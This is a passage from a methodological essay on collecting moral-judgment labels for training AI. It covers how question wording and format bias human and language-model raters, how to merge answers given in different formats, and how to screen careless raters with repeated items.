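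A more recent paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), examines how sensitive raters are to the wording of what they judge. The researchers reanalyzed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

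These figures overstate the effect of wording, because people also change their ratings when the wording stays the same. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The harm dataset had no exact repeats, so the 16.7% includes both sensitivity to wording and random error. Three pairs are also a small sample, and raters may have seen real differences between requests that the researchers thought equivalent.

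### Language models as raters

Language models are easier to test for slant than people are, because a researcher can ask each question in a new session, so the answer to one format cannot influence the answer to another. Models also show clearly how repetition can make a slanted result look more reliable. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, researchers asked GPT-3.5, a model that is now old, for its political orientation about a thousand times. It chose "strongly conservative" 99.6% of the time. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal" 99.3% of the time. It almost always picked whichever option came last, so another thousand runs in the original order would only have made it look more firmly conservative.

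Similar effects occur with moral questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' choices.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, set out to separate the causes. He gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of them at several levels of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers. The questions came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the model approved of an action or opposed it. Write p₊ for the probability of a verdict when "yes" expresses it, and p₋ for the probability of the same verdict when "no" expresses it. Then

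stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Answering "yes" condemns the nurse under one wording, and answering "no" condemns her under the other. The stance is 0.71 + 0.46 − 1 = 0.17 and the bias is 0.25. The stance can range from −1 (everyone excuses her) to 1 (everyone condemns her), so 0.17 is the pooled 58.5% on a different scale.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning turned off had the largest bias, −0.91, although Huang had fewer usable answers for it than planned. To have a bias that large, the model must have answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when he asked whether it approved and when he asked whether it opposed. These questions listed "yes" first. Huang also asked them with "no" first, which let him split the bias into 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. With "no" first, these two biases acted in opposite directions, so the total shrank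 to −0.49.

Comparing opposed yes-or-no questions can still miss a pull towards agreeing, because "yes" always expresses agreement and a pull away from the word itself could cancel it. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for agreement. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had shown almost no bias between opposed yes-or-no questions (−0.08), which alone would have ranked it among the least biased models. With letters, it had a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing, the largest of any model.

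The wording mattered most on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where θ is the model's underlying stance, m is the push from the format, s controls how gradually the answers change from one verdict to the other, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two formats give 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 percentage points. If it leans strongly one way (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. A pilot test that uses only obvious cases could therefore find almost no effect even when the format has a large effect on contested ones.

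Huang also had the models rate actions on scales that varied in length, direction and wording. The stances typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, much less than the largest yes-or-no biases. In another test, models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 both with the stances from the rating scales and with those from pooled yes-or-no questions. This supports using balanced formats to tell which dilemmas a model judges more favorably. It is weaker evidence that they measure the exact level of approval, because a bias of the same size on every dilemma would not change the correlation.

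Moral verdicts may depend on more than the response options. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how researchers ask for a judgment can affect whether a model blames or exonerates a story's narrator, even when the conflict stays the same.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how little repetition reveals about such effects. Seven language models labeled the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. The researchers kept the definitions and basic instructions constant but tried 12 task designs. They asked about hate speech and offensive language together or separately, showed tweets singly or in groups of six, and asked for a confidence score or didn't. Each model labeled all the tweets three times under each design.

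When runs were repeated with nothing changed, the median agreement between them was 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. The two figures are slightly different statistics, but the comparison across designs used the most common label from the three runs, which should have removed some of the random error. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design.

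| Sources of uncertainty included | Margin of error for offensive language |
|---|---|
| The choice of tweets | ±1.5 points |
| Also differences between runs | ±1.6 points |
| Also the task design | ±11.1 points |
| Also the choice of model | ±12.8 points |

A researcher who ran one model many times under one design would see only the small differences between runs. For offensive language, these had a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points, compared with 5.60 for task designs. If we treat the designs as a random sample of the reasonable ones, the error variance from these two sources when we average k designs with r runs each is

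5.60²/k + 0.36²/(kr)

The standard deviation stays at about 5.6 points however often we repeat one design, but running four designs once each lowers it to 2.8.

No simple correction would have worked for every model. Showing tweets in groups of six raised the share labeled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Asking both questions together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6 points but raised the models' use by almost 3. A design tested on people may therefore have different effects when a language model does the labeling.

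*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) varied the wording of the instructions, which Reiter and colleagues did not do. It found that prompts with the same meaning produced different labels, mainly on tasks that call for interpretation.

People seem less prone than language models to at least one of these biases. In a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, language models tended to give the same yes-or-no answer to opposed moral questions, while PsyPost reports that human participants showed no such bias. The invented 25-point gap is therefore more plausible for language models than for people.

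### No wording is known to be neutral

Pooling opposed wordings cancels their slants only if the slants are equal and opposite, and nobody knows whether they are. Write π for the share of people who would condemn the nurse under a neutral question. Suppose "Is it wrong?" raises this share by a, and "Is it permissible?" lowers it by b. The pooled share is then

π + (a − b)/2

The labels show that a + b is 25 percentage points, but not how much of that comes from each question. π is 71% if "Is it wrong?" is neutral and 46% if "Is it permissible?" is neutral. If both questions slant the same way, π lies outside this range.

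Adding an apparently neutral option does not remove the problem of wording. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* reports that when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer, the Moral Machine researchers replied that equality could be worded in two radically different ways.

The objection is right that 58.5% may not be the population's true view. But using only one wording would leave an unknown slant in place and remove the evidence of it. If π is between the two results, their midpoint is off by at most 12.5 points, while either result alone could be off by 25. A project can also report the whole range, which is more informative than a precise-looking average.

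Bias from the order of buttons is easier to balance than bias from wording. Swapping two buttons reverses the advantage of the upper one, so showing each order to half of the raters should cancel most of it. Wordings have no exact opposites, and designers can misjudge their effects. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare routes through a simulated town. In one small experiment, with ten people per question, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage judgments based on expected results. The only statistically significant effect was to bring the answers closer to judgments based on the quality of the driver's decisions.

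Writing more questions helps if their slants differ, but questions written by one team may share that team's outlook. A project could ask people who condemn the nurse and people who excuse her to write questions, and use an equal number from each side. This makes it less likely that all the questions lean the same way, though it doesn't guarantee neutrality.

Neutral wording matters less when the training target is the majority verdict. If 88% condemn the nurse under one wording and 76% under another, the majority label is the same under both. If the figures are 71% and 46%, the verdict depends on the wording, and the project should record that instead of choosing one verdict. Soft labels are more sensitive to wording, because even the 12-point difference between 88% and 76% changes what the model learns.

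A project can also include the question's wording in its definition of what it is trying to predict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in another experiment, with nine people per question. Their learning algorithms made different assumptions about what people were judging, so they worded the questions to match those assumptions, for example "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The answers shifted only slightly, but the algorithms more often learned to drive nearly optimally. In the nurse's case, a project could aim to predict how people answer "Is it wrong?" It would then not need to know whether that question is neutral, but it could not treat the model's output as evidence of what people consider permissible.

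## Combining answers given in different formats

Asking about a case in several formats reveals the bias in any one question, but it produces different kinds of answers. Raters may have said whether the nurse's lie was wrong, whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserves, and whether it was worse than telling the truth. Combining these answers into one label makes sense only if they all measure the same judgment.

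### One judgment or several

A rater can coherently think that the nurse did something wrong but deserves no blame, because she meant to be kind. A rater can also think that telling the truth gently would have been better, without thinking that the lie was wrong. Experiments can test whether raters actually draw such distinctions.

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) used stories about accidents and failed attempts. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the heat would do so, and whether the partner was burned. Separate groups of online volunteers answered different questions about the stories on seven-point scales. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

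| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment does she deserve? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Based on these results, a project could merge "wrong" with "forbidden" and perhaps "blame" with "punishment", but averaging all four would mix two different judgments about accidents.

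Later work supports a separate label for punishment more clearly than one for blame. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a filling bath to answer the phone; one child drowns and the other is fine. Among people who read about only one mother, the death raised punishment ratings by 0.79 standard deviations, wrongness by 0.44, blame by 0.39 and impermissibility by 0.26. The effect on blame was therefore closer to the effect on wrongness than to the effect on punishment, contrary to Cushman. The margins of error overlap, but the paper's other experiments with this story gave the same grouping. Similarly, O'Hara and colleagues found that blame for a drunk driver, averaged over the versions of their survey, was about 7.3 out of 9 whether the driver killed a pedestrian or missed one.

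The outcome of a story can also change what raters think happened earlier. In another of Kneer and Machery's experiments, people who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59%, compared with 47% among those who read about the lucky mother, and they judged Anna more negligent. Nobes (2023) found that perceived negligence substantially affected wrongness, blame and punishment, while the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Mental states*. They still group blame with punishment, though they acknowledge that many apparent effects of outcomes may come from such inferences about carelessness.

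Ratings of wrongness and impermissibility can differ for acts that are mean but within a person's rights. Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, in *Within your rights*, asked about an airline passenger who refuses to change seats so that newlyweds can sit together. On 100-point sliders, this and similar acts averaged about 36 from bad to good and about 62 from impermissible to permissible. The gap was smaller when a new group judged right and wrong instead of good and bad, with the acts 8 points below the average of all ratings for rightness and 13 points above it for permissibility. Raters' views about the person's rights predicted their judgments of permissibility but not of wrongness. The reverse was true of their views about what a good or bad person would do.

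Murray and colleagues found no such split in sacrificial dilemmas, which may explain why experiments that rely on them often treat the terms as synonyms. But Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, describes a runaway-trolley experiment in which 65% of one group called it permissible to sacrifice one person for several, while 49% of another group called the same act morally wrong. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", only about 35% should have called it wrong. The difference may partly reflect timing, since the first group judged a choice before it was made and the second judged it afterward. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that telling people an act was illegal made their ratings harsher on every question tested, and that the effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for "wrong". That difference between the words did not hold up when they analyzed the results by dilemma instead of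 by participant.

### Testing whether formats rank cases alike

Two formats can measure the same judgment and still give different averages. If "forbidden" is just a stronger word than "wrong", fewer people will call any given act forbidden, but the acts most often called wrong will also be the ones most often called forbidden. A project can therefore test whether to merge two formats by asking about the same cases in both and checking whether the cases come out in the same order.

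O'Hara and colleagues' 15 acts do well on this test. Ranking the acts by their average ratings under each of the four words gives rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. However, the acts ranged from eating sloppily in private to killing a pedestrian while driving drunk, and almost any two moral questions would produce the same order for acts that different. The test is informative only if it includes cases whose rank might depend on the format, such as accidents, failed attempts and refusals to do favors.

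Random error has the opposite effect, since it makes two formats look less alike than they are. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(R₁R₂)

If the average scores in the two formats have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, correcting an observed correlation of 0.68 for random error gives 0.68 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.68 / 0.72 = 0.94. The formats then agree almost as well as their random error allows.

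Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a fuller test, which compares at least two concepts, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose a project asks about both wrongness and blame, once as yes-or-no questions and once on seven-point scales, and scores 200 cases on all four measures. The correlations across cases might be:

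| | Wrong, yes/no | Blame, yes/no | Wrong, 1–7 | Blame, 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, yes/no | (0.85) | | | |
| Blame, yes/no | 0.60 | (0.82) | | |
| Wrong, 1–7 | 0.75 | 0.45 | (0.90) | |
| Blame, 1–7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.58 | (0.88) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities. The two measures of wrongness correlate at 0.75 and the two measures of blame at 0.72, which shows convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the same concept. Wrongness and blame correlate at only 0.43 to 0.45 when the scales differ, which is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the measures distinguish the two concepts. When the scale is the same, they correlate at about 0.6, and the additional 0.15 comes from the method. For instance, if the same raters answered both yes-or-no questions, a severe group would raise both figures for the cases it happened to receive.

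After correction for random error, the two wrongness measures correlate at 0.86, while wrongness and blame correlate at about 0.5 across scales. This project could therefore merge the two wrongness measures but should keep blame separate. If all the correlations between wrongness and blame had been close to 0.75, raters would apparently have been making one judgment under two names, and the project could have merged all four measures. A psychologist trying to show that a new test measures something distinct would count that result as a failure. There is no agreed cutoff, so each project has to decide how much mismatch to accept. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* updates the method by using a statistical model to remove measurement error from the correlations before comparing them.

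### Ways of merging the answers

The simplest approach is to convert all answers to one scale and average them, for example by counting "yes, it was wrong" as 7 and "no" as 1. Suppose everyone thinks a white lie was somewhat wrong. On the seven-point scale they give it a 4 or a 5, but when asked for a yes or no, they all say yes, which counts as 7. The lie's score then depends on how many labels of each kind it received. Converting the ratings to yes or no instead avoids this problem, but it discards the difference between a 5 and a 7, and someone has to decide whether a 4 counts as yes or no.

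Another option is to standardize the answers within each format by subtracting that format's average over all cases and dividing by its standard deviation. This corrects for a format that draws harsher answers or spreads them more widely. It works only if the formats covered comparable cases. If raters judged crimes with yes-or-no questions and white lies on the scale, standardizing would erase the difference between crimes and white lies. The result also shows only how the nurse compares with the average case, not whether raters thought she did wrong.

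Both methods assume that the steps of a rating scale are equally large, but the step from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 2 may mean more to raters than the step from 4 to 5. This assumption can change a study's conclusion. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found no significant difference in how much intent matters for different kinds of wrong, but that the difference became statistically significant under a model that treated the ratings as ordered categories.

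A latent-variable model avoids these problems by estimating a hidden quantity behind all the answers. Let θ be the wrongness of a case as raters on average see it. Each rater forms an impression equal to θ plus an error, which has a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ that depends on the format. The smaller σ is, the more precise the format. A rater answers yes if the impression exceeds a threshold c. On the seven-point scale, six thresholds t₁ to t₆ separate the seven ratings. This gives

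P(yes) = Φ((θ − c) / σ₁)

P(rating of k or lower) = Φ((tₖ − θ) / σ₂)

where σ₁ belongs to the yes-or-no question, σ₂ belongs to the scale, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

To estimate the thresholds and precisions, the project needs a set of cases that raters have judged in both formats. Suppose the scale's thresholds, estimated from those cases, are 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5, so that θ is measured in rating points. Suppose also that σ₁ is 2, σ₂ is 1.5 and c is 3.5, which means that people say yes when they would give a rating of 4 or more.

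Now take the nurse. Of 100 raters, 71 say that the lie was wrong. Since Φ(0.55) = 0.71, the yes-or-no answers put θ at 3.5 + 2 × 0.55 = 4.6, with a standard error of 0.27. Another 50 raters use the scale, and their average is 5.0. Away from the ends of the scale the average rating is close to θ, so this is a second estimate, with a standard error of 0.22. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives

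θ = (4.6/0.27² + 5.0/0.22²) / (1/0.27² + 1/0.22²) = 4.8

with a standard error of 0.17. The 50 ratings count for more than the 100 yes-or-no answers, and one rating is worth about three of them. We assumed that ratings were less noisy, but they also carry more information, because a "yes" doesn't show how wrong the rater thought the lie was. If the project needs a soft label, it can convert the result back into a proportion. With θ at 4.8, the model predicts that about 75% of people would say yes.

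The thresholds can also account for a slant if it affects all cases equally. In the earlier example, a threshold 1.3 points higher for "Is it permissible?" than for "Is it wrong?" would explain the drop in condemnation from 71% to 46%. As in Huang's formula, the same shift has less effect on clearer cases: where 95% of people say "wrong", it would lower condemnation only to 84%. But the model can't show which threshold is the true border between wrong and not wrong, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding a neutral wording.

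### How well ratings and choices agree

The same model makes predictions about pairwise choices. If raters pick whichever case gives them the stronger impression of wrongness, and their errors on the two cases are independent,

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((θ_A − θ_B) / (σ√2))

If σ is 1.5 and case A is one point worse than case B, 68% of raters should choose A. So single choices will often contradict the average ratings, even when ratings and choices measure the same thing. The fair comparison is between the average ratings and the majority's choice.

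*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) compares yes-or-no ratings with choices between pairs, using arguments on controversial topics such as whether to ban gambling. Raters said whether they would recommend each of about 6,300 arguments to a friend preparing a speech, and the share of yes answers became the argument's score. For 14,000 pairs, raters also said which argument most people would prefer. They chose the higher-scoring argument in 75% of the pairs, and in 84.3% of those whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, so agreement on random pairs would probably be lower.

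Random error explains some of the mismatch. When Toledo and colleagues split the raters of each argument into two groups, the groups' scores correlated at only 0.53. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that errors in the scores should reverse only a few percent of the pairs with a gap above 0.5, but almost 16% were reversed. Also, one question asked what the rater would recommend, while the other asked what most people would prefer. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably systematic.

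The choices themselves were mostly transitive, meaning that raters who preferred argument A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. This held for 96.2% of the 892 triplets that Toledo and colleagues could check, compared with the 75% that Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, calculates for choices made by tossing a coin. When every pair has been compared and all the choices are transitive, counting each item's wins gives scores that preserve the order. Amidei warns that vague criteria can break transitivity even if the rater is consistent. For example, a rater asked which of two acts is "worse" might judge the nurse against the son who lied to his dying mother by the kindness of their motives, but judge the son against the driver who dented a parked car by the damage done.

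Moral judgments can also change when people see two cases side by side. When Kneer and Machery asked separate groups about the two mothers, wrongness averaged 6.00 out of 7 for Anna and 5.17 for Beth. When people read both stories, 89% rated the two equally wrong. A model trained on the separate ratings would learn that Anna's act was worse, while a model trained on the direct comparisons would learn that the two acts were equally wrong. The labels can differ even if all the raters are careful, because seeing both mothers makes it easier to notice that they took the same risk, which a rater who sees only the drowning may overlook.

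A dataset that derives its comparisons from ratings cannot test for such effects. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1 to 5 of how acceptable actions would be in pictured situations, and tested whether AI models ordered pairs of actions as the ratings did. The models did so for only 53% to 62% of pairs whose average ratings differed by at least one point. Each average came from three raters, whose ratings of the same action typically had a standard deviation of 0.68. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.56, so some pairs one point apart may be in the wrong order. People who compared the two actions directly might also have ordered some pairs differently.

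### When to keep the answers apart

If the test for merging shows that two questions measure different judgments, the project should store a separate label for each and train the model to predict both. A user who wants to know whether the nurse deserves punishment can then get an answer to that question, not a mixture of views about her and about the lie. Only some kinds of cases may need separate labels. Murray and colleagues' results suggest that "wrong" and "impermissible" could share a label in sacrificial dilemmas but not in cases about favors nobody is obliged to do.

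The latent-variable model offers a way to detect when two formats agree on most cases but clash on one. In the example above, the nurse's score is 4.6 from the yes-or-no answers and 5.0 from the ratings, a gap of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.34, which could easily be chance. If the 50 ratings had averaged 3.0 instead, the gap would be 1.6 points, almost five times its standard error. Merging the two formats would then give a θ of about 3.6 and a prediction that 53% of people would say yes, compared with the 71% who actually did and the 40% implied by the ratings alone. Because the merged label would describe neither set of answers, it would be better to mark the case as format-dependent and keep both results.

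This check needs a fair number of labels for each case. With only five in each format, even a gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance, so a small project does better to test groups of cases together, such as all the accidents. If a large project checks 10,000 cases and marks every gap larger than about two standard errors, it will mark about 500 by chance alone, so it should set a stricter limit or collect more labels on the suspicious cases before marking them.

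A marked case can stay in the dataset. Park and colleagues also asked raters whether the text, the picture or both had determined their judgment. When three raters gave three different answers, the researchers marked the item as ambiguous and left it out of the task that depended on this label, but kept it for the others. Similarly, a project could leave the nurse out of a test that requires a single verdict and still use her case to train a model whose input includes the question's wording and response scale.

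## Using repeated items to find careless raters

Some raters never read the cases, and they add noise in every format. Showing a few cases twice can help find them, because someone who hasn't read a case has no opinion about it to repeat. But careful raters also contradict themselves, so a badly designed screen will mostly exclude careful raters.

### The procedure

Researchers choose a few cases, mix second copies of them in among the others, and count how often each rater gives both copies the same verdict. They then exclude raters whose match rate falls below a cut-off, which they should set before seeing any results.

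Attention checks and known-answer questions can also help find careless raters. An attention check tests whether people read instructions, for example by telling them to pick "strongly disagree" whatever they think. A known-answer question is an ordinary item whose answer the researchers consider beyond dispute. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked people how harmful AI-generated images were, and mixed in five plainly harmless ones, such as a picture of an Irish dog. Repeated items need no answer key, so a rater who condemns every lie and a rater who excuses every kind lie can both pass if they answer consistently.

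The more memorable a case is, the further apart its two copies should be. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, mostly asked people to choose between two political candidates. They repeated the question after a few similar ones, usually with the candidates' positions reversed. Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) reports that putting zero, one, two or three questions in between made little difference among 208 people. In another test, with 106 people, those who claimed to remember the candidates recalled their own earlier choice no better than those who did not. Moral stories are more memorable, so a moral dataset needs a longer gap, preferably with the second copy shown on another day. The project can also change names and swap the order of the answers, but changing anything morally relevant makes the second copy a new case.

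Raters who remember their earlier answers are less of a problem here than when the aim is to measure the swap error. A careful rater who recognizes an easy case and repeats his answer should pass the check anyway, and one who didn't read the case the first time will remember little that could help him pass.

Swapping the answer buttons when a case is repeated also helps catch raters who always click the same position. If the buttons stayed in place, someone who always clicks the upper one would give matching answers on all six repeated cases. If the buttons swap every time, his answers match on none of the six, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of happening to someone who clicks at random.

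### What six repeated cases can show

Suppose a project repeats six cases, and a rater's two verdicts match with probability a on each. The probability of exactly k matches is then

C(6, k) aᵏ(1 − a)⁶⁻ᵏ

The probability a that a rater gives the same answer when a case is repeated is 0.5 for someone who picks at random between two answers, and one minus the flip rate for a careful rater. If the flip rate on hard cases is 25%, slightly above the estimates for the contested kidney pairs, a careful rater matches on all six cases with probability 0.18, on five with probability 0.36 and on four with probability 0.30, for a total of 0.83. A rule that requires at least four matches therefore excludes 17% of careful raters. On easy cases, with a flip rate of 2%, even a stricter rule excludes hardly any.

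| Repeated cases | Matches required | Careful raters excluded | Random clickers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 of 6 | 17% | 34% |
| Hard | 5 of 6 | 47% | 11% |
| Easy | 5 of 6 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Easy | 6 of 6 | 11% | 2% |

The difference matters more when careless raters are rare. If 50 of 1,000 raters click at random, a project using hard cases and the four-of-six rule excludes 33 of the clickers and 161 careful raters, so 83% of the people it excludes were careful. With easy cases and the five-of-six rule, it excludes about 45 clickers and 5 careful raters.

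To screen raters, a project should repeat easy cases. Repeating ten easy cases and requiring at least nine matches would exclude 1.6% of careful raters and pass 1.1% of random clickers. With hard cases, a project would need about 40 repeats to bring both error rates down to around 5%, which is too many for most projects.

Raters who are careless only some of the time are harder to catch. Someone who clicks at random on 30% of cases and reads the rest properly will match himself on about 74% of easy repeats and has an even chance of passing the five-of-six rule. Spreading the repeats across the whole session can at least help the project notice raters who tire toward the end.

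Nearly everyone agrees that a driver should not dent a parked car and leave. For easy cases like this, checking whether a rater's answers are correct is a stronger test than checking whether they match, because two wrong answers match just as two right ones do. Six repeated cases produce twelve answers. If a careful rater answers each correctly 99% of the time, which corresponds to the 2% flip rate, a rule that requires at least eleven correct answers excludes 0.6% of careful raters, the same as the five-of-six rule. It passes only 0.3% of random clickers, compared with 11% under the five-of-six rule.

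The known-answer test is better wherever the answer is beyond dispute. Repeats are most useful for cases on which individuals are sure of their view but disagree with one another. For example, two raters might give opposite verdicts on eating meat and each stick to theirs for years, and an answer key would mark one of them wrong. Researchers can find such cases in a pilot study by looking for items with divided answers and low flip rates.

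### Why attentive people still change their answers

Screening can remove only the inconsistency that comes from careless people. Jenke and King's experiments suggest that this is a small part of the total. The flip rate averaged 23.0% across the 53 of their 59 surveys for which they estimated it. They also examined a 1948 American election study that asked people twice, a month apart, how they would vote. Allowing for people who dropped out, between 11% and 33% changed their answer, so the problem predates online surveys.

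Political scientists have traditionally blamed inconsistent answers either on respondents having no real opinions or on researchers asking bad questions. To test the second explanation, Jenke and King compared the original wordings of four questions from a long-running American election survey with later versions meant to improve them. The flip rate rose slightly for two questions and fell by somewhat more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. However, each test had only 106 to 120 participants, split between the two wordings, so the margin of error was roughly 16 percentage points and an improvement of ten points could easily have gone undetected.

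Their test of priming was larger, with 1,037 people. If people answer according to whatever is on their mind, showing them the same material before both copies of a question should make their answers more consistent. Some groups read statements about, for example, the importance of young or empathic politicians. Two of these statements changed the share of people choosing a particular candidate by about 11 percentage points one of the two times the question was asked, but none significantly changed the flip rate. Priming can shift both answers in the same direction without making them disagree.

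Jenke and King then asked respondents whether worries about work, money or family had preoccupied them just before the survey, and whether their minds had wandered during the last question. They also recorded how long respondents took.

| Respondents | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Not at all preoccupied | 21% |
| Very preoccupied | about 34% |
| Reported no mind-wandering | 21% |
| Reported mind-wandering | about 31% |
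| Spent two seconds on the question | about 50% |
| Spent ten seconds or more | about 22% |

People answer repeated questions less consistently when they are rushed or distracted. Jenke and King gave randomly chosen groups different time limits, and the flip rate was 26% with six seconds and about 50% with two, which is what coin tosses would produce. In a survey of 237 people about when abortion should be legal, a subject closer to morals, preoccupied respondents changed their answers more often on all four repeated questions.

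Even in the steadiest groups in the table, people with nothing on their minds contradicted themselves 21% of the time, and those who took their time did so 22% of the time. Keeping only one of these groups would lower the average flip rate from 23% to 21% or 22%, and the swap error from about 13% to 12%. If random clicking were the only difference between the whole sample and its attentive members, 7% of respondents clicking at random would be enough to explain the gap.

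Attention checks made poor filters. People who failed them did change their answers more often, but results on the checks were about as inconsistent as answers to ordinary questions, and the share of people who passed ranged from 30% to nearly all, depending on the check. Jenke and King recommend asking people how preoccupied they are instead, because only 6.2% changed their answer to that question during a survey. Some of that consistency may come from memory, since an answer like "slightly preoccupied" is easier to recall than a choice between two invented candidates. About 34% of respondents said they were very or fairly preoccupied, so dropping them all would remove a third of a project's raters for a gain of at most about two points.

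They attribute the remaining flips to what they call intrinsic human stochasticity, meaning that some randomness is part of how people decide. In one experiment, they told participants that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for each of four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best odds, yet 45% of participants didn't vote that way. Across eight such studies, an average of 50.5% departed from any fixed rule. In another experiment, webcams tracked where 609 people looked. The more their gaze differed between the two showings of a question, the more likely they were to change their answer. A rater of the nurse's case might similarly dwell on the patient's pain one day and on the family's grief the next.

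The voting studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who votes for B in one office out of four may be splitting his votes deliberately, because he expects B to be better a quarter of the time. That is a poor strategy, but it isn't random. People also don't add a fixed amount of randomness to every answer, since they almost never changed their choice on kidney pairs with an obvious answer. Jenke and King point out that 20% of people changed their choice even between candidates who differed on all six listed features, but such candidates can still be evenly matched. Whatever the explanation, most inconsistency on difficult choices comes from people who are paying attention, and this is the finding that matters for screening.

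### Three screens in practice

In *PriorProof*, Somani (2026) used repeated items to check expert raters. Four mathematicians judged which of two proofs took the less standard route. Among 100 comparisons, Somani showed 12 pairs of proofs three times each. Someone clicking at random has a one in four chance of giving the same answer all three times, so they would be consistent on about 3 of the 12 pairs. Three of the mathematicians were consistent on 11, 11 and 9 pairs. Somani excluded the fourth, who was consistent on only 4.

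That score alone would not have justified excluding the rater, because a random clicker reaches 4 or more 35% of the time. The rater's speed was better evidence, with a median of about seven seconds on comparisons designed for 90 to 120 seconds of reading. Somani devised the consistency test after he had calculated results with all four raters and become suspicious of one. He discloses this, but a researcher who chooses a screen at that stage can, even unintentionally, choose one that removes inconvenient answers. Paying each rater $1,500 did not prevent careless rating.

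Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026), in *XPASS-VIS*, asked 145 people to rate the beauty of about 650 artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos each, over two weeks. Twelve items of each type appeared twice. The researchers flagged anyone whose average difference between first and second ratings was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean. They also flagged people who gave nearly the same rating to everything, whom the repeated items would not catch, and people who answered more than 20% of items too fast. In all, they excluded 16 people. The remaining raters' two ratings of the same item still differed by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

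A cut-off based on the group's own average adapts to how difficult the items are, but it fails when many raters are careless. Suppose all careful raters have the same small repeat error, all careless ones have the same large error, and c is the share who are careless. Careless raters then exceed the cut-off only if

√((1 − c)/c) > 2.5

which requires c to be below about 14%. Above that, they raise the mean and the standard deviation so much that the rule catches none of them. A project can avoid this by taking its cut-off from a trusted group of raters.

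Raters can also be screened for consistency without repeated items. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, gave a language model ten of a rater's labels on possibly offensive comments and had it predict the rest. If the predictions were poor, they called the rater inconsistent. One rater, for instance, had marked a mild comment against government control of abortion as offensive and a harsher comment on the same side as not offensive. Their preferred cut-off kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in the other.

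Excluding 30% to 45% of raters is hard to justify by carelessness alone. People can be hard to predict because they have an unusual outlook or notice details the model misses, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably tell justified disagreement from inconsistency. Different models also flagged partly different people. When each model flagged the less predictable half of the raters, any two models both flagged 60% to 68% of the people flagged by either, compared with 33% for two random halves. The model usually predicted the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents better after the screen, but this is partly circular because the researchers had removed the people whose views were hard to predict.

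### Careful raters who fail

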